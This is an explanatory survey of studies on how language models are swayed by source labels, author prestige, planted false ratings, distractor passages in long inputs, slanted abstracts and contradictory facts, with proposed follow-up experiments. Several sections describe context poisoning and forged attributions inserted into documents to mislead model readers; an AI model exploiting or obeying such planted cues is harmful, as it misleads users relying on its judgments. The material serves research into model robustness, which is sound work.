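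Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to answer as it had before the repetition, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When the choice was between an agency and no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for the agency. They trained only this small model and do not know whether the method works on ordinary documents.

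### The same paper under different names

Peer review offers a more realistic test, because the model judges a full paper and the author's name should not matter. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten PNAS research articles. They presented each paper without an author or under one of 40 invented names, with an affiliation at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. The model could initially identify who really wrote six of the papers, so the researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

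Showing an author's identity lowered the share of reviews that recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, or about 25% of the average rejection rate of 6.7%. When the model acted as an editor deciding whether to send a paper out for review, its rejection rate hardly changed.

The 25% figure compares papers that have a named author with papers that have none, so it does not measure the effect of prestige. The gap between famous and little-known universities was only 0.5 points, which suggests that papers from little-known universities also did better than anonymous ones. This fits the finding that models favour a table with any source over one without.

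The size of the fall is also uncertain. Howell and colleagues collected 80,000 reviewer decisions with a named author but only 500 without one, and the model rejected the paper in roughly 8% of those 500. If the rejections were spread evenly over the ten papers, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, which is more than the fall itself. It would be smaller if one or two papers accounted for most of the rejections.

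The evidence that prestige affects quality scores is stronger. The editor's scores were about 1% lower for the little-known universities, and the penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences. The difference is small, but these were high-quality published papers, and a difference of that size could change the decision on a borderline paper.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) did include rejected papers. Nine models reviewed 252 submissions to a machine learning conference, which were labelled with the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured the higher-ranked group, although most ratings were tied. One model wrote in its review, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons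 and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%.

For seven of the models, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which shows preferences that whole-number ratings hide. Ministral 8B's ordinary ratings of accepted papers tied in 94.2% of comparisons, but on the weighted averages the higher-ranked university won 68.6% of the time and lost 26.6%. A win can be as small as a hundredth of a point, so these figures show how consistent the preference is but not how large.

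Another audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), found no effect of university prestige when Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large scored 165 conference submissions. Qwen's average score was 7.43 out of 10 without author names, 7.44 with prestigious universities and 7.38 with obscure ones. But the models' scores also barely varied with the quality of the papers. Without figures or author names, both models gave clear rejects and clear accepts average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Scores this insensitive may not reveal a preference for prestige even if the models have one. The obscure universities were also fictitious, so the models could not have learned negative associations with them.

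All the models in these three audits date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests on the leading models of 2026. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), a September paper on authors' reputations, still relies on audits from 2025 for its claims about AI reviewers. The closest evidence on newer models is Shapira and colleagues' work on stated reliability, but they did not vary the source while keeping a full document fixed.

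### A role given to the model

The person who writes the prompt can also influence how a model reads a document without adding any claims to the document. Asaad and colleagues asked twelve open models to give each company filing two scores from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). One score could take the user into account, while the other had to be a neutral reading of the evidence, and they told the models in the prompt that this neutral score must not depend on the user.

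In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 read eight passages from a Coca-Cola filing of October 2023. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments but faced a tax dispute that could cost billions. In the role of an investor who only buys shares, the model gave a neutral score of +0.20 and recommended buying. From the same passages, in the role of a short seller, who profits when a share falls, it gave −0.30 and recommended selling. Asaad and colleagues chose this filing because it showed an unusually large disagreement, so it is not typical.

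On average, four of the roles moved the neutral score by 0.20 when the role could also affect which passages the model received. About 69% of that effect remained when the passages were the same for every role, so the effect came mainly from how the models interpreted the evidence.

The effect was much smaller when the prompt described the user instead of the model. Replacing the short-seller role with a profile of a user worried about large losses reduced the change in the neutral score by 73% for the median model. For Coca-Cola, the neutral scores under the two matching user profiles and with no profile were all between +0.10 and +0.20.

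Unlike a planted cue, a role contains no answer or claim about the company, so a changed score is not deference to a false statement. Part of the change may also come from conflicting instructions. The short-seller prompt instructs the model to look for hidden liabilities and downside risk, while another line instructs it to keep the neutral score independent of its role. A source label contains no such instruction and is relevant only to the credibility of the claim beside it.

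In Fin-Bias, the "investor" role in the prompt is the same in the clean run and the run with a false rating, so it can't explain the difference between them.

### When a source deserves weight

Giving some sources more weight makes sense if they are more reliable and the attribution is genuine. A civil registry is more likely than a random social media user to have someone's birth date right. As with a headline rating, the right weight depends on how often such a source is wrong.

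But an attribution inside a document is only text. In their experiment, Schuster and colleagues made a table appear to come from a registry by typing the registry's name above it. Anyone who can insert a false claim can do the same, and has good reason to choose the most trusted name available.

Suppose that registries are right 99% of the time, but 30% of the documents that cite one are forgeries with false information. A claim that cites a registry is then right only 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%, of the time. If ordinary users are right 80% of the time and nobody impersonates them, the reader should trust a user's claim more than one that cites a registry. The usual ranking of sources would be a mistake here, even though registries themselves are still right 99% of the time.

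Ignoring sources altogether would also be a mistake, because most attributions in ordinary documents are probably honest. How much to trust an attribution depends on who could have written it. An attribution in a hospital system that records which staff member made each entry deserves more trust than one on a web page that anyone can edit.

In peer review, even a genuine attribution may deserve no weight. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information about the work in their experiment, because the text was the same under every name. That is true of the experiment, but a reviewer who sees one paper doesn't know that the name is uninformative. A laboratory's record might help the reviewer judge whether the study was run as described, which can't be proved from the paper alone. The stronger objection to weighing names is that it's unfair. Journals that hide authors' names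 want each paper judged on its content, even if the names would have been mildly informative.

### Checking a source or reacting to its label

A model given only the document cannot verify an attribution. At most, it can judge whether the claim sounds like something the named source would say. An experiment can show that a model checks its sources only if it also gives the model something to check them against.

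For the Oracle report, this could be a tool for looking up the brokerage's published ratings. The model's task would be to state the brokerage's current rating. The researcher would vary both the source of the SELL claim and whether the published rating agrees with it:

| Source of the SELL claim | Published rating | Model that checks | Model that reacts to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brokerage's own report | Sell | Sell | Sell |
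| The brokerage's own report | Hold | Hold | Sell |
| An anonymous forum post | Sell | Sell | Often rejects the claim |
| An anonymous forum post | Hold | Hold | Often rejects the claim |

The second and third rows are the most informative because the label conflicts with the published rating in those rows. A model that checks the rating would answer according to it, whichever source made the claim.

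The published ratings would have to come from a source the document's author cannot alter. Otherwise the lookup would return more unverified text. The researcher should also let the model decide whether to use the tool, and log when it does. A model that looks up a hold rating and still answers "sell" has seen the rating but not followed it. None of the experiments on sources described here gave the models such a record.

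## Do the length of the document and the place of the cue matter?

Fin-Bias cannot show whether a false cue has more influence in a long document than in a short one, or in one place than in another. Its reports average about 4,000 tokens, and the false rating always comes first. The medical questions in MedMisBench are much shorter still.

People often give models far longer texts. The extra text may contain more evidence against the cue, more misleading material, text irrelevant to the question, or a mix of these. More evidence may help, since in MedMisBench a true statement beside the false ones prevented many wrong answers. Most experiments on long inputs have studied misleading and irrelevant text. They suggest that neither does much harm at the length of an analyst report, but that both can in inputs many times longer.

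### Varying length and misleading text separately

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how accuracy depends on the length of an input and on how much of it is misleading. (A different Gao and colleagues tested models' memory of share prices.) Each input contained a passage with the answer to a factual question, plus enough other passages to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

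Some of the other passages were hard distractors, which came from a Wikipedia search on the question but did not contain the answer. The rest were filler, which consisted of random Wikipedia passages in one version and a few repeated sentences, such as "The grass is green", in the other. Gao and colleagues tested four open models with about 1 to 80 billion parameters, using 200 questions for each combination of length and distractor share.

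The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the models in Fin-Bias. The questions come from the Natural Questions dataset, and the filler is the repeated sentences.

| Share of hard distractors | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| 1% | 89.0 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 82.5 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

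With filler alone, accuracy hardly changes as the input becomes 32 times longer. Replacing all the filler with hard distractors lowers accuracy by 6.5 points at 4,000 tokens and by 25 points at 128,000.

At the greatest length, the first few distractors do most of the damage. Raising their share from zero to 10% lowers accuracy by 14.5 points, 58% of the total loss. If every distractor did equal harm, the first 10% would cause 10% of the loss. (The paper gives the 58% figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but its detailed results show 58% for Llama-3.1-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B.) The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows the same pattern with smaller losses. Its accuracy at 128,000 tokens falls from 91.5% to 84.5% with the first 10%, and to 77.5% when all the other passages are distractors.

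At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's performance does not drop when distractors rise from none to 10% of the input. But 10% is only about three passages in a short input, compared with about a hundred in the longest, so the table mixes the effect of length with the effect of having more distractors.

The published results allow a rough separation of the effect of filler from the effect of hard distractors. The next table compares accuracy as filler grows, using only the combinations with 1,300 to 1,600 tokens of hard distractors (about a dozen passages).

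| Total tokens | Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B, repeated sentences | Llama-3.1-8B, random passages | Qwen3-Next-80B, random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40% | 85.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 8,000 | 20% | 88.0 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| 16,000 | 10% | 88.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | 5% | 85.0 | 77.5 | 88.5 |
| 64,000 | 2% | 86.5 | 81.5 | 90.5 |
| 128,000 | 1% | 85.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about five points. With a dozen distractors and repeated sentences as filler, length has no visible effect on Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. With random passages as filler, its accuracy falls by about ten points, and nearly all of the drop occurs beyond 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy stays level even with random passages. Ordinary irrelevant text can therefore lower accuracy somewhat, but not for every model. Qwen2.5-7B is more sensitive and loses accuracy at the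 greatest lengths on two other question sets, even when the filler is repeated sentences.

Gao and colleagues also shortened inputs of 131,000 tokens in two ways. One series started with 20% hard distractors, and they deleted only random passages. The other started with 80%, and they deleted only distractors. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both series as the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens. Deleting distractors was clearly better only at the last step, when their share fell to 3%. So once an input contains many distractors, its length matters more than exactly how many there are.

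Unlike a planted cue such as the SELL line in the Oracle report, these distractors do not state an answer to the question, although a Wikipedia passage on the right topic may suggest a wrong one. Gao and colleagues also count every wrong answer, whether or not it came from a distractor, so their results do not measure deference. When a single sentence states an answer outright, the amount of misleading text is a poor guide to its influence. The SELL line makes up only about a quarter of one percent of a typical report, yet the models in Fin-Bias often gave the false rating.

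### How attention could explain the pattern

Gao and colleagues attribute the early damage to how a model divides its attention. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*.

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, components called attention heads score every earlier token for its relevance to what comes next. The softmax function then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. If we treat each sentence as a single unit with a score *s*, the formula is:

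*attention on sentence i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))*

Because of the exponential, each extra point of score multiplies a sentence's weight by about 2.7. If the sentence with the answer scores 5 and 50 irrelevant sentences each score 0, the sentence with the answer has a weight of exp(5), or about 148, and the others have a weight of 1 each. The sentence with the answer therefore receives 148 ÷ (148 + 50), or about 75%, of the attention.

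Now replace one irrelevant sentence with a decoy that also scores 5. The share of the true sentence falls to 148 ÷ (148 + 148 + 49), or 43%. More decoys reduce it further, but each one takes less than the one before:

| Decoys among the 50 other sentences | Attention on the true sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |

The first decoy takes 32 points, while the last forty together take only 7.

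Gao and colleagues measured the real scores in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small set of heads that retrieve information from the input. The passage with the answer scored 2 to 3 points above the hard distractors and 7 to 10 points above the repeated sentences. On average, the distractors scored 5.83 points higher than the filler, so one token of distractor text had as much weight as exp(5.83), or about 340, tokens of filler. If distractors make up 10% of the other text, their share of the competition for attention is:

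*(0.1 × 340) ÷ (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) = 97%*

Irrelevant text has a different effect in this account. Suppose a document with one decoy gains 1,000 more irrelevant sentences, each with a score of 0. The true sentence's share falls from 43% to 11%, but the decoy's share falls in the same proportion, so the decoy gains no advantage.

Ghaffari and colleagues add a reason why irrelevant text might still do harm. Scores vary partly by chance, and a longer input has more sentences that could score unusually high. Suppose each sentence has one chance in 1,000 of scoring high enough to draw attention away from the true sentence. The probability that none does is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of sentences, which is 90% for 100 sentences, 37% for 1,000, and close to zero for 10,000. Only sentences that could plausibly compete with the true one count toward the total. This would fit the results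 for Llama-3.1-8B, where varied Wikipedia passages did harm but copies of the same few sentences did not.

The theory simplifies by assuming that the scores are independent and normally distributed. When Ghaffari and colleagues checked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the scores were not normally distributed. The highest scores did grow at roughly the predicted rate in Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues also tried adjusting the softmax function so that the highest-scoring text received a larger share. In theory this should have helped the model find the answer, but it lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model had learned to work with the usual setting.

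Also, a model has to attend to the SELL line even to reject it, so attention to the line doesn't show that the model believes it. The attention argument explains how a model can lose track of the right passage in a long input, but it explains less about why a model would follow a false verdict when all the contrary evidence is readily available to it.

### One decoy among fifty sentences

Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence with a secret numeric code among 50 others and asked Gemma-3-4B for the code. They then replaced some of the 50 with decoys that had the same wording but a different code. One decoy cut accuracy by a third, and two cut it by two thirds.

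These results are less dramatic than they look, because nothing in the test as described marks one of the codes as the right one, so even a perfect reader could only guess. The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from picking one of the codes at random.

| Decoys | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
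| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Each row rests on 15 trials, so one answer changes a result by almost 7 percentage points, and the two columns agree about as closely as such small samples allow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that decoys lead a model away from an answer it could otherwise have worked out. In another version, the other sentences also gave codes, but a single word in the label set them apart, as in "backup code". The model then answered correctly every time, whether there were 20, 50 or 100 of these sentences.

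A fairer test uses questions that do identify the right sentence. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 lists of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens long, and asked questions such as which castle belongs to the fictional character Stannis Baratheon. Both models answered every question correctly when the other 299 records were about unrelated objects. When those records used the same sentence pattern to name other characters' castles, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Only Claude's drop is statistically clear, and even that is uncertain because 35% of the calls to Claude failed and returned no answer.

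One small experiment comes close to testing the same decoys at different lengths. Ghaffari and colleagues placed a fact and several decoys among sentences from a novel and asked GPT-4o for the fact. It answered correctly in ten out of ten trials with 100 sentences, and in eight out of ten with 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values. Ten trials at each length are too few to establish a decline. A model with 90% accuracy at every length would score ten out of ten in 35% of such tests and eight or fewer in 26%.

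The same team ran a larger test of length on GPT-4.1, with 100 questions that each require combining two passages. The model answered 66% correctly at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000, 59% at 128,000 and 57% at 512,000. The extra passages were on assorted subjects and contained no planted false answers. Accuracy was stable up to 32,000 tokens, eight times the length of an average Fin-Bias report, so length is unlikely to explain the deference of the stronger models in that study.

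### Longer input, shorter reasoning

Long inputs can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models difficult mathematics problems, first alone and then after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. Every model wrote a shorter reasoning trace and solved fewer problems when the extract was present.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Correct, problem alone | Correct, with Shakespeare |
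|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

The cut was even larger for gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science questions. It wrote 66% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview also wrote less on these questions, but its accuracy did not change.

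The extract did not seem to confuse the models. In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues read, Qwen3-32B briefly called it irrelevant and moved on. The part of the trace before the first possible answer became 12% shorter, while the part after it, where the model checks its answer, became 36% shorter.

To see whether the extra text itself caused this, they took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again, so the reasoning up to that point was identical in every condition. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the input. The frequency of words that often signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "alternatively", fell by about half or more.

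This could matter for false cues, since a model that stops at its first answer may not report a contradiction. But nobody has tested this. Shakespeare's plays contain no false claim about the problem, and solving an equation differs from judging a document. In MedMisBench, more reasoning made some models easier to mislead, so a shorter trace does not always mean more deference. Most of the models in Fin-Bias write no separate trace, so this effect could not apply to them.

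### Earlier and later text

Yang and colleagues found that models favour the first of several conflicting texts. In some of their tasks, a model summarises short texts that disagree but are all legitimate, such as opposing opinions on a policy. A balanced summary would draw on them about equally.

They measure each text's influence with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A separate small model calculates how likely the finished summary is given different combinations of the texts. A text's influence is how much more likely the summary becomes, on average, when that text is added. The table gives the first text's share of the total influence for Llama-3.1-8B. The even share is 1 divided by the average number of texts.

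| How the texts differ | Average number of texts | Even share | First text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They describe different things with the same name | 2.9 | 34% | 69.0% |
| They are more or less specific | 5.4 | 19% | 38.4% |
| They take different points of view | 4.5 | 22% | 35.0% |

The first text has between 1.5 and 2 times its even share. The other six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also favour it. Yang and colleagues report that shuffling the texts does not remove the preference, so it seems to come from the first text's position rather than its content.

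These summary tasks contain no false text, so they don't test whether a model accepts a false claim. A further experiment by Yang and colleagues links the preference for the first text to wrong answers. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read each text alone, and then as it read all of them together. The combined activity leaned toward the first text. When they shifted it toward the average of the separate readings, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.4% on questions where some of the evidence was misinformation, and from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions that depended on dates. Excessive reliance on the first text probably caused some of the original errors, although the adjustment may also have helped in other ways.

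Models also seem to use true information more easily when it comes at the start. Ghaffari and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B 40 questions, each with 20 passages, and varied the position of the passage that held the answer. The model answered 21 questions correctly when that passage came first, and 13 to 16 when it came anywhere else. Earlier research found that other models used the beginning and end of an input better than the middle. Forty questions are too few to tell whether Gemma-3-4B also uses the end better than the middle.

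A cue that comes late in a document can also mislead models. In Carletti and colleagues' test, a false forecast misled several small models even though it came after the readings that contradicted it. The forecast's apparent authority may have mattered more than its position, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models favor the earliest statement.

In Fin-Bias, the first sentence might be especially influential for two reasons. Models may give extra weight to whatever comes first, and they may also have learned that analysts state their rating there. If position matters, any false statement would have more influence at the top of a document. If the convention matters, the SELL line would lose influence in the middle of the Oracle report, where a rating looks out of place, but other kinds of false statement might not.

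### Order in one prompt and timing in a long task

All of these experiments on order put everything in one input, so "first" means earliest in the text. For an AI research agent, which searches for sources over many steps and then writes a report, "first" also means earliest in time.

Suppose such an agent is assessing Oracle and finds a web page that falsely claims the company has lost its largest cloud customer. If the agent finds the page at the first step, later searches may turn up evidence against the claim, or the agent may drop the claim when it condenses its notes. Neither can happen if it finds the page just before writing the report. Late claims could therefore do more damage than early ones in a research agent, even if the same model favours the earliest text when it reads everything at once.

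An experimenter could separate the two effects by stopping the agent before it writes and recording everything it has collected. The experimenter could then give the model the same material in a single prompt, with the false page first in one version and last in another. If the order made no difference there, but late pages still misled the agent more often in the full task, the likely cause would be that the agent had lost the chance to check them.

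Earlier steps can affect later ones even when the two are unrelated. In another condition, Rodionov and colleagues gave the models a problem after an exchange about a different one. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote 58% fewer reasoning tokens than when it saw the same problem alone, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% fewer, the largest cut in the study, but its accuracy fell by only one point. A research agent may take dozens of steps before it writes, so its final reasoning could be shorter for this reason as well.

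### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have varied both the length of the document and the place of a false cue while keeping the cue and the evidence against it the same. Gao and colleagues varied length and the share of distractors together, but they shuffled the passages and did not plant false answers. Ghaffari and colleagues note that they did not test how the effect of different distractors changes with length, and they recommend that future work do so.

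The Fin-Bias reports would suit the experiment. The researcher would start with reports somewhat shorter than 4,000 tokens and keep the body of each in one block. Text that has no bearing on the rating, such as descriptions of products from unrelated companies, would surround the body and bring the total to 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The false rating would appear at the start of the whole text, directly before the body of the report, or at the end of the whole text. Its wording would need to read naturally in all three places, as in "Our rating on Oracle Corp. is SELL."

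Each length also needs its own clean run, because the added text may change the model's rating even without a cue. Testing two false ratings at three positions, plus the clean run, takes seven runs per report at each length, or 28 in total. For 200 reports, the model would read about 300 million tokens. Leaving out the longest version would reduce this to about 120 million.

The simple attention model predicts that irrelevant text would weaken the cue and the evidence equally, so the cue effect would stay about the same at every length. The effect may instead grow with length, because extra text could make it harder to combine evidence from across the report, or could shorten the reasoning, and either would weaken the evidence more than the SELL line. The effect could also shrink, since a model can easily miss a single sentence among 128,000 tokens, particularly if the sentence is not near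 the start.

A second version of the experiment could lengthen the reports with real evidence, such as the company's accounts or a transcript of its call with shareholders. Long documents usually contain more evidence as well as more irrelevant text. Comparing the two versions at the same length would show whether the added evidence reduces the cue's influence enough to offset the effect of a longer document.

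## Do models miss the conflict, or see it and follow the cue anyway?

A model might rate Oracle a sell because it failed to detect that the SELL line conflicts with the rest of the report, or it might have detected the conflict and still given the line more weight than the evidence. Studies of other tasks have found models of both kinds. Pointing out the conflict could help a model that missed it, but would add no new information for a model that had already detected it.

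One test is to give the model the same altered report in a separate run and ask whether the rating in the first sentence fits the rest. A model that sees the conflict but follows the cue anyway should say that the rating doesn't fit, yet still answer "bearish" when asked for a rating, while a model that misses the conflict should say that it fits.

Averages alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a model follows the false rating on 30 of 100 reports and, when asked directly, detects the conflict on 80. The same totals could arise in two ways:

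| Reports | Conflicts detected if the model follows the cue whenever it misses the conflict | Conflicts detected if noticing makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 where it follows the false rating | 10 | 24 |
| 70 where it does not | 70 | 56 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |

The experimenter therefore has to compare the two answers report by report. The experimenter also has to ask the direct question about a control group of unaltered reports, because a model that flags a contradiction in every report would otherwise appear to detect all the real ones.

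Even then, the question itself may prompt the model to look for a conflict. People can read past a misprint and find it at once when told there is one. A correct answer shows that the model can detect the conflict, but not that it did so while choosing a rating.

### Two names for one singer

Models rarely mention even a plain contradiction when the task doesn't ask about it. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 12 models sets of news articles into which they had inserted two contradictory facts. In one article, the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax is John Delcroft, and in another it is John Ashwren. The model had to name the vocalist. Other questions were about the editor of a newspaper, the chief executive of a company or the chairman of an organisation, all invented.

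The articles were about 1,000 or 25,000 words long. In the main test, the two facts were in different languages, drawn from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. Each model answered 2,400 questions at each length.

Across all 12 models, 0.3% of answers on short texts and 0.1% on long ones named both people. GPT-5-mini did so most often, but only 23 times in 2,400 on the short texts. Results were similar when both facts were in the same language.

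The models left out the second name partly because the prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name". Östling and Kurfalı removed that sentence and repeated some of the runs. The table shows how many of 3,000 answers named both people, including answers to questions where both facts were in the same language.

| Model and length of text | With the demand for a name only | Without it |
|---|---|---|
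| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5-nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5-nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Without the demand for a short answer, GPT-5.2 named both people in 37% of its answers on short texts, so the short format had hidden much of what the model could report. In the other 63%, it gave one name as fact, though it could have added the other. This doesn't prove that it missed the second name, because a model asked who the vocalist is might notice two candidates and pick one.

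The results for GPT-5-nano are better evidence that models miss the conflict. When the text grew from 1,000 to 25,000 words, the share of answers with both names fell from 12% to 0.4%, although the question stayed the same. The model could still search the text, since it failed to find either name only 16 times in 3,000. If it had merely preferred brief answers, the length of the text should have made little difference.

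Östling and Kurfalı ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have revealed more conflicts. They contrast their results with a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions. Those models could reason at length and were told to look for contradictions.

When a model gave only one name, Östling and Kurfalı tested whether language decided the choice by swapping the languages of the two facts and checking whether the answer changed. On the long texts, GPT-5.2 chose the same language both times, and so changed its answer, in 649 of 1,200 comparisons (54%). When one fact was in English and language decided the choice, it gave the English fact 90% of the time. (The paper's claim that other factors decide at least 90% of cases rests on comparing the count for a single language pair with all 1,200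 comparisons, when each pair has only 120.) A user would receive a confident answer that depended on the language of an article, with no sign that another article disagreed.

This test differs from Fin-Bias because nothing in the articles shows which name is right. It measures how often models report a conflict, but not whether they follow a false statement that the evidence contradicts. The conflict is also explicit, which makes it easier to find than the one in the Oracle report.

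### Slanted medical abstracts

Some models are swayed by slanted writing that they can recognise when asked. Medical researchers call writing "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the trial's results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on abstracts of 30 cancer trials. None of the trials found a statistically significant difference on its main outcomes, yet every abstract overstated the benefit of the treatment.

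For an earlier experiment on human experts, other researchers wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. In one pair, the original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", with results slightly in its favour. The rewritten version concludes that treatment A was not more effective. Both versions hide the names of the treatments.

Yun and colleagues first gave the models a definition of spin and asked whether each abstract contained it. The models averaged 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, or about two mistakes in 60 abstracts, and GPT-4o Mini reached 85%. Some of the weakest models gave the same answer every time.

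In separate runs, the models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the earlier experiment with the same abstracts, it raised the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers by only 0.71 points. The experts also judged the trials with slanted abstracts to be somewhat less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed the spin and discounted it.

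All 22 models were more swayed by spin than the experts were on the question about benefit, including the six that detected spin with more than 80% accuracy. An inability to recognise spin may well explain this for models with close to 50% accuracy, but it can't for a model that labels almost every abstract correctly.

The models that were good at detecting spin could still have overlooked it while rating the treatments, because only the detection prompt told them what to look for. A further test makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. Yun and colleagues told the models which abstracts contained spin and advised scepticism, so the models no longer had to notice the spin themselves, yet more than half of its average effect on their ratings remained.

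Part of the remaining effect is reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts differ from the originals in content as well as tone. In a trial of a method for finding precancerous cells, the original abstract reports a favourable result among women with mildly abnormal tests, while the rewritten one reports that the rates for all women did not differ significantly. GPT-4o Mini rated the two versions 7 and 3, and some of that gap reflects the different evidence. But the human experts read the same pairs, so the difference in content doesn't explain why the models' ratings moved almost five times as far as theirs.

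When the models summarised the abstracts for a ten-year-old, the summaries also kept the spin. Yun and colleagues had three of the models, but no human readers, rate the summaries. Depending on the model, those based on slanted abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit.

In a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, the models detected spin less well (60%) and it swayed them less (1.99 points). But GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions in that set and may have left some spin in them. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

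### Knowing which source is better

The gap between recognising a fact and using it is clearer in newer models. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 short fictional cases in which sources disagree. In one case, two observers' reports conflict on whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One observer got seven of eight earlier reports right, and the other got only four.

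In one run, the model says which observer has the better record. In another, it says which location the evidence supports better. Zhang and colleagues then exchange the two records and leave everything else unchanged:

*effect of the records = share choosing "lower" when that observer has the better record − share choosing "lower" when the other one does*

An effect of 100 points means that the model always chooses the report of the observer with the better record, and zero means that the records make no difference to its choices. In a related set of cases, Zhang and colleagues measured how the order of the reports in the prompt affected the model's choices. In those cases, a positive figure means that the model favours the first report, and a negative figure means that it favours the later one.

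The table shows the results on the 300 most tightly controlled cases for the eight models that nearly always identified the better observer. The first column of figures is in percent and the others in percentage points.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of the records | Effect of print order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 1.0 |
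| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | −8.2 |

GPT-5.4 always identifies the more reliable observer, but this hardly affects its choice. Zhang and colleagues also make the case-by-case comparison that the spin study lacks. In cases where a model identified the more reliable observer both before and after the exchange, the effect is still 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. Misreading therefore doesn't explain why these models ignore the records.

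The other five of the 13 models are smaller. They identified the better record between 0% and 87% of the time, so some of them may fail at this first step.

Ignoring the observers' accuracy records isn't always a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues do not mark these choices right or wrong. The cases also include a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day, and someone who believes that binders seldom move could reasonably stay with that location whichever observer is more reliable. If the two reports were the only evidence, a reader who took the accuracy records at face value should favour the better observer by seven to one, because that observer is right seven times for each mistake and the other is no better than chance.

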